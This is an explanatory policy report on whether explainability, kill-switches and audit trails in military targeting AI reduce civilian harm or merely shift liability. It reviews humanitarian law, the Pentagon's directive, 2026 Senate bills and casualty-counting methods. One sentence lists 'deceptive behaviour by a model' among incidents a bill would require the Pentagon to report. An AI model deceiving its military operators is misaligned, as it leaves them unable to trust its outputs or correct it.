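# Do explainability, kill-switches and audit trails in military AI reduce civilian harm or only shift liability?

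## The question, the three safeguards and the law on civilian harm

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in software that helps people find and choose targets, and in weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Governments, humanitarian organisations and campaigners want these systems to have three safeguards: explainability, so that users can see why a system gave a particular output; a kill-switch, so that a person can stop it; and an audit trail, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. People who favour these safeguards usually expect them to reduce harm to civilians. Sceptics suspect that the safeguards will shift blame without reducing civilian deaths.

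Civilian harm means death, injury or damage to civilians and civilian objects from military action, whether the attacker foresaw it or caused it by mistake. It is hard to find out whether a safeguard reduces this harm. On the night of 2–3 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that month that machine-learning software had helped to identify them. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died when a strike hit a parked car a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Reporters from The Independent and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, asked whether AI had caused the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point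 in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

If the attacker cannot tell which strikes involved AI, nobody can compare civilian harm with and without AI, let alone with and without a particular safeguard. A proper audit trail would have solved the spokesperson's problem, but it would not have saved al-Rawi, because investigators consult the record only after the strike.

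### Four possible outcomes

A safeguard can change how much harm occurs, who answers for it, both, or neither.

| | Responsibility stays where it was | Responsibility moves |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm falls | An analyst sees that a nomination rests on a mistranslated message and drops it | Logs expose a recurring fault, the government has to answer for the deaths, and it repairs the system |
| Civilian harm does not fall | A stop button exists, but nobody ever has time to press it | The same strikes go ahead, each now bearing the name of the operator who clicked "approve" |

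"Merely shifts liability" is the bottom right-hand cell. Liability here covers criminal guilt, military discipline, compensation and state responsibility. It can pass from a manufacturer to an operator as easily as from an operator to a commander.

The lower row also covers cases where harm rises. Suppose that explanations cut harm per strike, measured in civilian casualties, from 0.5 to 0.3, and that the reassured commanders increase strikes from 100 a month to 300. Casualties then rise from 50 a month to 90. The numbers are invented, but a safeguard can improve every decision and still increase total casualties if it leads commanders to strike more often.

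The cells also do not stay fixed over time. Those who become liable for deaths may take more care, so a shift in liability can later reduce harm. Whether that happens probably depends on who becomes liable. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examined the US military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that errors recur because the military learns little from them. In the part on reform, which she wrote without her journalist co-author, law professor Oona Hathaway argues that wider criminal liability for individuals will not reduce errors caused by faulty systems, and that it is better to press states on their duty to correct those systems. Her argument draws on case files and no one has tested it as a policy, but it gives a reason to track who becomes responsible as well as whether responsibility shifts.

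### Advice, autonomous weapons and the targeting cycle

What a safeguard can do depends on the machine's role in relation to the person using it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that the user makes a general decision in advance, for example about the type of target, and the weapon applies it to particular objects. A supervisor may be able to override the weapon, but it can fire without the supervisor's input. A decision-support system analyses data and suggests targets or actions to a person, who decides. It may flag a vehicle, forecast a troop movement or recommend a strike.

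An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same error, an attack follows only if someone believes the output and acts on it. That is why Blanchard and Bruun list real-time kill-switches among the measures for autonomous weapons, and argue that safeguards for decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

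Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons are hard to separate in practice. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself. An operator who approves whatever appears on the screen has also effectively turned a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) use the word "support" but warn that it assumes a benefit to human judgement that may not exist.

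Military doctrines divide targeting differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several into a cycle of four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision-support software can be used in almost any of them. The software that US commanders have used against Iran, for example, can rank target lists before an attack and review damage reports after it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

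*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike through six stages, which help show where each safeguard acts. Algorithms scan satellite images of a town and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre. The military then tracks every phone that enters the area around the centre. One phone sends a text, and an automatic translation renders part of it as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo, and a profiling system scores his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, the threshold for classing him as a member.

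The explanation for the score of seven is evidence the analyst can open: social media posts, six calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks, and three journeys near an enemy base. With only three minutes, the analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. A drone then finds people loading crates onto trucks. Object-recognition software classes them as military-aged males by their size and gait, and the analyst urges a strike before the convoy leaves.

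A kill-switch can be used from about this point until impact. A commander can withhold the order, or an operator can call off the attack if, say, children climb out of a truck. The audit trail records events from the first satellite image onward, but people use it at the last stage, when they assess the strike, and in any later investigation. Because the cycle repeats, what they learn can protect people like Christo in later strikes.

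The placement is a simplification. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, want auditability and human control at every stage from target development to post-strike assessment, and they want engineers to build in explainability from the outset. An operator could also use an explanation during an attack, but the time to read one comes mostly before approval, and even then there may be only three minutes to do so.

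### What the safeguards consist of

"Explainability" covers tools of very different strength, the weakest of which is a confidence score. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, gives the example of a system that predicts with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. If that figure is accurate, about 150 of every 1,000 vehicles with that score are not enemy tanks, and the operator cannot tell from the score which ones they are.

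A list of the factors that raised the score is more useful, because a person can question whether six phone calls prove anything. Source data, such as the original text message, the raw video and the date of the image, are more useful still. An operator with enough time and skill can use them to find the mistranslation. The ICRC asks that users be able to understand and challenge outputs and check them against another source. It also asks that users have enough time to deliberate, which no display can provide.

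How well a system's output can be explained depends on the type of software. Older decision-support software follows written rules. Nadibaidze and colleagues mention a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a formula that explains the result. Machine-learning systems extract patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists often find it hard to trace how an input led to an output. The reasons shown on screen may therefore be a simplified account of what the model did, and a plausible account of a wrong output doesn't help anyone.

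Some checks before approval serve a purpose related to explainability, although they do not explain the machine's reasoning. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a targeting tool from the software company Palantir that requires operators to search chosen data sources for schools, hospitals or housing near a proposed target.

A kill-switch is any means by which a person can abort an attack or disable a system. The simplest is a veto before launch. Others divert or disarm a weapon in flight, or shut down a whole system that has begun to act in unintended ways. Kill-switches also include automatic self-deactivation, in which a weapon disarms itself after a set time, outside a set area, or when it loses contact with its operator. A switch that a person must press works only if that person notices the problem, has a working communications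 link and has time to act. The commander of an autonomous system may have none of these. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for automated systems, points out that such a system may act where communications are down and faster than a commander can intervene. Self-deactivation works without a communications link, but only for dangers that the designers foresaw.

An audit trail is a preserved record of inputs, outputs, human actions and times from which a decision can be reconstructed. A thin version records only that an officer approved target 412 at 14:07. A full one also stores the software version, the data it used, the evidence the officer opened and for how long, and the video from the weapon. The thin version helps identify someone to blame, while the full one might show that the officer had forty seconds and a bad translation. A label is another variant. Airwars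 reports that the US agency that analyses satellite imagery now attaches a standard disclosure to AI-generated intelligence products. Access matters as much as content, since a log that only the unit concerned can open will seldom expose that unit's mistakes.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already limits what attackers may do to civilians. The central rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

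Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not in military use. A threshold of seven out of ten is hard to reconcile with that presumption.

Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck's study of customary law for the ICRC concludes that the rule binds parties in civil wars as well as in wars between states. There is no agreed method for applying it. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* quotes an Israeli military manual that says there is "no set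 formula" for weighing civilian damage against military benefit. Lawyers judge the commander on the information reasonably available at the time. As Gisel's report observes, that information rarely becomes public, so outsiders struggle to tell a lawful death from an unlawful one.

The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to give effective warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

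An explanation can help with verification, and a kill-switch can help with cancellation. But the duty to cancel begins only when the problem "becomes apparent", so a kill-switch does little without fresh information. The article on precautions contains no duty to keep a record, so the case for audit trails rests on states' obligation to investigate and repress violations. Blanchard and Bruun fear that opaque systems and long chains of developers and users will undermine that obligation. Under all three rules the legal judgement belongs to a person, and the ICRC insists that nobody can transfer it to a computer program.

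### Two routes to civilian deaths

Civilians die in attacks when the attacker makes a mistake, most obviously by striking the wrong target, or when the attacker strikes a lawful target having accepted in advance that civilians will probably die. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, makes a similar distinction. The safeguards affect the two cases unequally.

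The US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 was a mistake. The military believed it was attacking an Islamic State facilitator in a car carrying explosives, but it killed ten civilians, including the aid worker driving the car and seven children. Hathaway and Khan found other kinds of error in the American files, including undetected civilians near the target, civilians who walked into the area after the weapon's release, and secondary explosions. The resulting deaths were also mistakes, because nobody had weighed and accepted them beforehand, although people commonly call many of them "collateral damage".

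CNA, an American research organisation, had analysed several thousand real incidents before it published *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), which sorts the causes of civilian harm into three types of collateral damage and two of misidentification. CNA's full report describes one mechanism, "misassociation", in which a pilot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq attached correct information about a threat to a place where there were civilians. An operator might catch that error if the system shows which report goes with which location, but has almost no chance if it shows only a high score. If someone notices the error after launch, a kill-switch may still save the civilians, and if no one notices until after the strike, a good record can help prevent a repeat.

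All three safeguards can work as intended without preventing civilian deaths that a commander has accepted. Suppose a commander correctly identifies an enemy headquarters, expects a strike to kill ten civilians, judges that number not excessive and orders the strike, which kills ten civilians. The explanation confirms the target, no new fact gives anyone a reason to press the kill-switch, and the audit trail documents a careful decision.

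The toll on this route depends on how much harm commanders are willing to accept. Some forces express this as a number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, above which a strike needs higher-level approval. The number can be very low. David Deptula, a retired American general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria, because their restrictions ruled out some attacks unless it was completely certain that they would cause no collateral damage. None of the three safeguards lowers this number, and computation may even make a high one easier to accept. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires and so normalise civilian harm.

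The safeguards can still help if the estimate of ten deaths is wrong. If software produced the estimate, an explanation can expose a mistake, such as assuming that an apartment block was empty at night. Records comparing estimated and actual deaths over hundreds of strikes could show that a force always underestimates. But if the estimate is sound and the commander still finds ten deaths acceptable, explanations, kill-switches and records have no error to correct, and only a lower cap on permitted civilian deaths would save those people.

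## What existing and proposed rules require

The main bills on military AI that US senators introduced in 2026, like the Pentagon's existing policy, regulate what a system must show its operator, who can stop it and which records the force must keep. The bills would not lower the number of civilian deaths a commander may accept. Rules of this kind mostly apply to deaths that begin with an error. How many of those deaths they would prevent depends on their wording, which tends to be vaguest about how much time an operator gets to think.

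### The Pentagon's directive

The US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The phrase does not mean that a person must approve each target.

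The directive includes all three safeguards in some form. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask for further input, which amounts to an automatic shutoff. The audit requirement is weaker. The directive adopts the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable methods, data sources and design procedures. An investigator could use these to learn how engineers built a system, but not who approved a strike or on what evidence.

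On civilian harm, the directive requires developers to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines to include unacceptable collateral damage, but it gives no number. Senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, judge whether a weapon is good enough, and they must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon had said little in public about which weapons had gone through these reviews, or with what result. The defence act for fiscal 2025 added a yearly report on approvals and deployments, but it goes to the defence committees of Congress.

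Which requirements apply also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform at the centre of the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

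A directive binds the department only until its leaders change it. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite this one. In January, according to Liang, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, a policy that led to the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

### What the Senate bills would add

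One reason to prefer legislation is that a defence secretary cannot rewrite it. Of the five most relevant bills, Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly each sponsored one, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed sponsored the fifth together. Just Security's comparison of the bills, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), finds that most treat human judgement as the main protection against the risks of military AI, and that none defines "meaningful human control" comprehensively.

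Every bill except Slotkin's would require some understanding from operators. Kelly's would require commanders and operators to understand a weapon's operational context, through training and design features that help them do so. Schiff's would require operators to assess whether the system's outputs comply with US and international law. Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* comes closest to requiring explanations. Whoever is responsible for a high-risk application would need access to the information required to understand the basis of its significant outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". This exception could nullify the requirement, because the clause demands less of a model the harder it is to explain. A parallel clause would require weapons to be explainable as far as practicable "consistent with military necessity", which allows another exception.

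None of these clauses specifies how much time an operator should have for a check. The analyst who had three minutes to check Christo's score could have completed every course the bills require and still skipped half the evidence.

The clauses on stopping a weapon are firmer. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require that operators be able to activate, terminate or disable a system. Gillibrand's bill calls for the "authority and practical ability" to pause, override, deactivate or terminate. The word "practical" is useful because a commander who has lost the communications link still has the authority to stop a weapon but not the ability. The bill also repeats the directive's rule that a weapon must break off, or ask for input, when it cannot stay within its limits. An operator supervising an autonomous weapon must be able to intervene "before unacceptable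 levels of damage occur", though the bill does not define "unacceptable".

Gillibrand's proposal would require logs sufficient for oversight, investigation and after-action review. Kelly's would require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions, and Schiff's would set up repositories of incidents and system failures. Just Security finds little guidance in any of them on which records the military must keep to reconstruct a decision that AI influenced. An official under time pressure might argue that a log of only approvals and times is enough.

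The bills are much more specific about who is accountable. Schiff's bill would designate a commander accountable under military and international law for each engagement or class of engagements. Gillibrand's would require an identified decision-maker, or a chain of decision-makers, for each application, and the Pentagon would have to identify these people when it notifies Congress. Knowing this in advance may make a commander more careful, unless target nominations arrive too quickly to allow it. Gillibrand's text contains no penalty for officials who ignore it and no right to compensation for injured civilians, so even shifting responsibility would depend on other laws.

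Most of the checking stays inside the Pentagon. Under Gillibrand's bill, an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman must approve a high-risk application in writing. Congress normally gets 15 days' notice, but in "extraordinary circumstances" it can come up to 48 hours after deployment has begun. The bill is stricter with autonomous weapons. It bans them, with listed exceptions such as the supervised defence of a base against incoming attacks. The Pentagon could field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress passed a resolution naming the system and its mission, and that authorisation would lapse after three years. Coons and Reed would also give Congress a chance to object when the secretary wants to exempt certain weapons from review.

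| Text | Systems covered | Nearest approach to a test of civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (policy in force) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Minimise unintended engagements |
| Slotkin (bill) | Autonomous weapons, nuclear launch, domestic surveillance | Error rate no higher than that of trained human operators, as a condition of a waiver |
| Schiff (bill) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Tests with a realistic civilian presence |
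| Gillibrand (bill) | Autonomous weapons and software that supports lethal targeting, among others | Legal review, with no measure of harm |
| Kelly (bill) | Systems that use force | A permanent civilian-harm office, with no link to the AI clauses |
| Coons and Reed (bill) | AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Exemption for supervised weapons judged "safer and more reliable" than alternatives |

The right-hand column contains little. Schiff's testing rule is the most practical entry, because a classifier that performs well on an empty range may fail in a street market, and a test with civilians present could reveal that before anyone dies. But the bill sets no pass mark for the test it requires. According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of the civilian harm an AI system might cause, and none covers reviews after AI-assisted strikes.

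Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within seven days about certain incidents, including stolen model weights, poisoned training data and deceptive behaviour by a model. The list does not include strikes that kill civilians. The Pentagon would have to report such a strike only if it involved one of the listed incidents, or if the secretary decided that national security or the department's operations called for notice.

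### Slotkin's error-rate condition

Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act consists almost entirely of three prohibitions, one of which bans autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgement and supervision. The secretary of defense could waive that ban in extraordinary national security circumstances. One condition for a waiver is a demonstration that the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators performing similar functions.

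This is one of the few standards in these texts that a system can measurably fail. An early version of Maven would have failed it. Just Security reports that in early tests the system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Test conditions therefore matter, because a developer who tests only in clear weather can pass a system that will perform far worse in snow.

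A bigger difficulty is that "error" covers both taking a civilian object for a military one and missing a real target. In an invented example, operators and a machine each classify 1,000 objects, of which 900 are civilian and 100 military. The operators wrongly flag 9 civilian objects and miss 31 military ones, an error rate of 4%. The machine wrongly flags 27 civilian objects and misses 3 military ones, an error rate of 3%. The machine passes if only the overall rate counts, even though it puts three times as many civilian objects at risk.

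Counting wrongly flagged civilians separately would fix this, but it would not offset a rise in the number of strikes. A rate also doesn't distinguish between a misidentified shed and a misidentified school. The comparison needs a baseline too, and someone has to decide whether its human operators are tired, rushed and short of translators, as they might be in war, or well rested in a laboratory.

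Even a well-drafted error-rate condition would apply only when the secretary wanted to waive the ban on autonomous weapons. It would never apply to Maven, which is decision-support software. The Senate's defence bill adopted Slotkin's three prohibitions but dropped the waiver, which strengthens the ban but also removes the error-rate condition. The Coons and Reed exemption for weapons "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives uses a looser comparison and does not specify whether "safer" means safer for civilians or for the crew.

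### The defence act for fiscal 2027

Stand-alone defence bills seldom pass, so their sponsors try to add the text to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Congress already uses the act to regulate military AI to a limited extent. The fiscal 2026 act requires a standardised framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

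The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its fiscal 2027 bill. Section 1647 largely follows the Coons and Reed text and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. It covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which the section defines as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, to ensure compliance with the law, and to understand the weapon's operational context. Liang lists further requirements, including fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of "target selection data and logic".

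That last phrase is the best wording on audit trails in the American texts. A record of the data and logic behind Christo's score would contain the six phone calls and the mistranslated message, so an investigator could find the fault. The Senate bill also calls for training in how to question and override AI outputs. Section 1653 requires the secretary to issue regulations to keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

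Section 1647 touches on civilian harm in two places. One provision would sort systems into two tiers by the human judgement needed to reduce risks to the department's personnel and to civilians. Another would require reviews to consider the risk to "nontargets". The section would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but civilian deaths would enter it only if someone recognised them as the result of a failure. If a profiling system works as designed but gives an innocent man a score of seven out of ten, an operator may see nothing to report.

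The bill would give the Pentagon's office for operational testing the new job of confirming that systems work in realistic conditions. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, so the office may have few people left to do the work.

The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. Section 1502 would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Section 1524 would order an update of Directive 3000.09 to include requirements on human responsibility and intervention, auditability, traceability, testing and training, but would not specify what those requirements must say. Its main strength is its scope. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes language that extends the guidelines to systems for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering,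 or engagement recommendation". This would cover nearly all the software in Airwars' fictional strike, including the program that scored Christo days before anyone proposed an attack.

According to Just Security, neither bill limits the pace or scale of operations, and the US military tends to balk at restrictions on either. Under a rule that a person must be able to override recommendations, that person has much less time to consider each one at several hundred a day than at ten.

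The fight over the act has mostly been about other matters. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, and Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their own chamber's version the week before for the same reason. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a final text of 4,110 pages, which the House Rules Committee was due to consider the next day. According to Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, the two chambers appeared to be on different paths, because the Senate wanted to combine the act with other legislation, including temporary government funding. The act was not yet law. Sections 1647, 1653, 1502 and 1524 come from the chambers' earlier bills. They show what each chamber was willing to propose, but negotiators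 could keep, merge or drop any of them, so they may not end up binding the Pentagon.

### Britain, the European Union and the UN talks

Britain also relies on policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out principles that require the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and those in charge to mitigate unintended harm. Weapons that select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or limits set in advance. JSP 936, a 2024 ministry directive, turns the principles into duties for the ministry's own projects. The principles set no measure of civilian harm, and, as in the United States, the department that buys and uses the systems also checks them.

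The EU AI Act requires all three safeguards for high-risk civilian systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must keep automatic logs, be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and allow human oversight, including through a "stop" button or similar control. Providers must also make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should prompt doubt. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including software used only to nominate military targets. The preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the better framework for lethal force.

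International law has moved slowly. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its expert group works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the targets an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. Later drafts from the group's chair added the idea of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Deactivation fits easily with these limits, since a weapon that shuts itself down after an hour operates for a limited time. Delegations have found it harder to agree on whether to require that systems be predictable, traceable and explainable.

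The group's task was to produce elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", in time for the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. This left open whether the result should be a treaty or a declaration. Only a protocol that states adopt and then ratify would bind them, so agreement on elements would not by itself create a rule. The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which leaves decision-support systems largely to national policy.

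### The case for binding rules and the resistance to them

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, makes an influential argument for binding rules. It argues that if a fully autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody intended or could foresee, nobody will usually answer for the deaths, because the commander will lack the guilty mind that criminal law requires and manufacturers have strong defences against civil claims. Human Rights Watch holds that this matters for future victims as well as past ones, because the prospect of punishment deters. It called for a ban on such weapons, and has since campaigned for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. An audit trail alone would not solve the problem, since even a perfect record of an unforeseeable error would not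 identify anyone guilty of it.

The American sponsors ask for less. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe Kelly's aim as ensuring that humans retain authority over lethal force as the military uses more AI. The advocacy group ARI (2026) similarly asked the armed services committees to ensure that members of the armed forces hold final authority over lethal autonomous weapons. Both assume that people with authority will use it to prevent harm. This is plausible for an operator who has time and good information, but much less so for one who has to validate hundreds of nominations. The sponsors' texts do not define the line between these cases.

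Some governments resist a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, and India has called a binding instrument premature. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. Under its *Political Declaration* of 2023, which has no legal force, states should use auditable methods and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The United States has also argued that new restrictions could lead to more civilian deaths. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it cited munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, and software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians, as uses of autonomy that reduce harm.

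The American argument is stronger against a blanket ban on autonomy than against the safeguards, since self-deactivation is itself a kill-switch. The claim that existing law suffices is more persuasive, because distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whatever software a commander uses. But the rule on precautions does not require a record, and a commander's duty to cancel an attack is of little use if nobody has a way to stop the weapon. Most governments want to go further than the objectors. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for more consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Russia or Belarus alone could have blocked the text under the weapons convention, which works by consensus. North Korea is not a party to it.

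## How civilian harm from strikes is counted

Testing whether any of these rules saves civilians requires counting how many die with the rule and without it. Armed forces assess reports about their own strikes using flight logs, weapon video and intelligence that nobody else can see. Independent monitors collect accounts from residents, relatives and journalists. Military and independent totals for the same campaign can differ by a factor of five or more, and a gap that large could easily hide the effect of a better explanation or a fuller log.

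### How the US military assesses a report

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), an instruction on civilian harm, sets out the American procedure. A report of harm can come from the unit that fired, from intelligence, or from outsiders such as charities and local media. An assessment cell at the responsible command checks that the report includes a date, a time, a specific location and some indication that US forces may have caused harm. If something is missing, the cell should ask the source for it where practicable. The cell then looks for duplicate reports and searches operational records for a matching strike. If it finds no matching strike, the command can drop the report.

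If a strike does fit, assessors who took no direct part in it decide whether it "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. They can meet this standard without imagery. When they cannot settle on a number, they may give a range or its upper bound. They must reopen a case if new information could change the result. A finding of harm does not mean that anyone broke the law.

The instruction also required the army to build a single database of assessments and investigations, which would have made it much easier to compare one year or one weapon with another. According to Margulies's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, RAND, a research organisation, had criticised the US military for lacking the means to monitor trends in civilian harm. The database was on track to enter use on 1 October 2025, but the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the army had stopped paying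 for it. According to a report shared with The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and the department is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

### How Airwars counts

Airwars researchers gather every public claim of civilian harm they can find, from international news to Facebook pages that commemorate a town's dead, and sort the claims into incidents. They then grade each incident using the categories in Airwars' *Methodology*. An incident is "confirmed" if a belligerent has accepted responsibility. A "fair" incident has at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed strike nearby on that date. An incident with only one source is "weak", even if the claim includes names and photographs. An incident is "contested" when sources disagree about who attacked or whether civilians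 were harmed, and "discounted" when the evidence suggests that the dead were fighters, that another party killed them or that no civilian was harmed.

This method can find people whom no pilot or drone operator saw, such as a family inside a house. It works badly where residents cannot speak freely. The Yemen Data Project, which records air strikes in Yemen, warns that independent accounts from Houthi-controlled territory are becoming scarce, so its open sources increasingly come from one side. Monitors also usually can't tell from the ground why a force chose a target or whether software suggested it. Only the attacker's records can show that, and US Central Command could not establish whether software suggested the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

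### Two totals for Iraq and Syria

The US-led Coalition that began bombing Islamic State in 2014 has confirmed 1,475 civilian deaths in 368 incidents. Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* estimates 8,264 to 13,360 deaths in 1,561 incidents graded fair or confirmed, 5.6 to 9 times the official figure. Airwars excludes from its estimate another 7,879 to 12,584 reported deaths in contested incidents. In some of these, sources may blame both Coalition and Russian aircraft for the same attack.

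Most of the gap between the Airwars and Coalition death counts comes from incidents that the Coalition never accepted. Airwars counts about four times as many incidents as the Coalition, but only 1.3 to 2.1 times as many deaths per incident.

The Coalition accepted few of the reports it received. By November 2017 it had received 1,799 and found 208 credible, according to task-force figures in The Independent, though almost 700 reports were still open at the start of that month. Responsible Statecraft's *US quietly releases new report on civilian casualties* (2022) describes a later batch of 68. The Coalition found 10 of these credible and 53 not credible, and set aside five as duplicates. Some reports are wrong, and Airwars itself discounted 229 incidents, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the assessors were careless.

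After The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of the Coalition assessors' files, Airwars staff looked up cases in which the Coalition had asked them for details (*In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths went nowhere*, Responsible Statecraft, 2022). Of the 70 cases they could match to a file, the Coalition accepted causing harm in three. Most assessments stopped at a checklist on which a single "no" made the report "non-credible". In at least 18 cases the assessors had reached that verdict before Airwars replied, and the staff found no sign that anyone reopened the file. In 15 cases the assessors closed the file rather than search several areas.

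One file concerned strikes that reportedly killed up to 22 civilians in eastern Mosul on 3 January 2017. The Coalition asked which casualties occurred in which of three neighbourhoods. Airwars sent the exact time and coordinates of an air strike in one of them, Ma'moon. The Coalition then closed the case, saying it had carried out no strikes in Mushayrifa, a different neighbourhood.

The 70 cases are probably not typical of all reports, since the Coalition likely asked for help with those it found hard to locate, and Airwars has an interest in defending its own evidence. But the Mosul file records a bad reason for rejecting a report, whichever total is more accurate. Even when the Coalition accepted an incident, the number of deaths could remain in dispute. After coordinates from Airwars helped it identify strikes in the Syrian town of Tabaqa, the Coalition admitted one death and one injury,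 while residents had reported 10 to 20 deaths.

The 2023 instruction addresses several of these faults by telling assessors to search a wide enough area and period, go back to the source and reopen cases. An AI assistant might help clear a backlog like the one in 2017, but working faster would not have helped in Mosul, where the assessors already had the coordinates.

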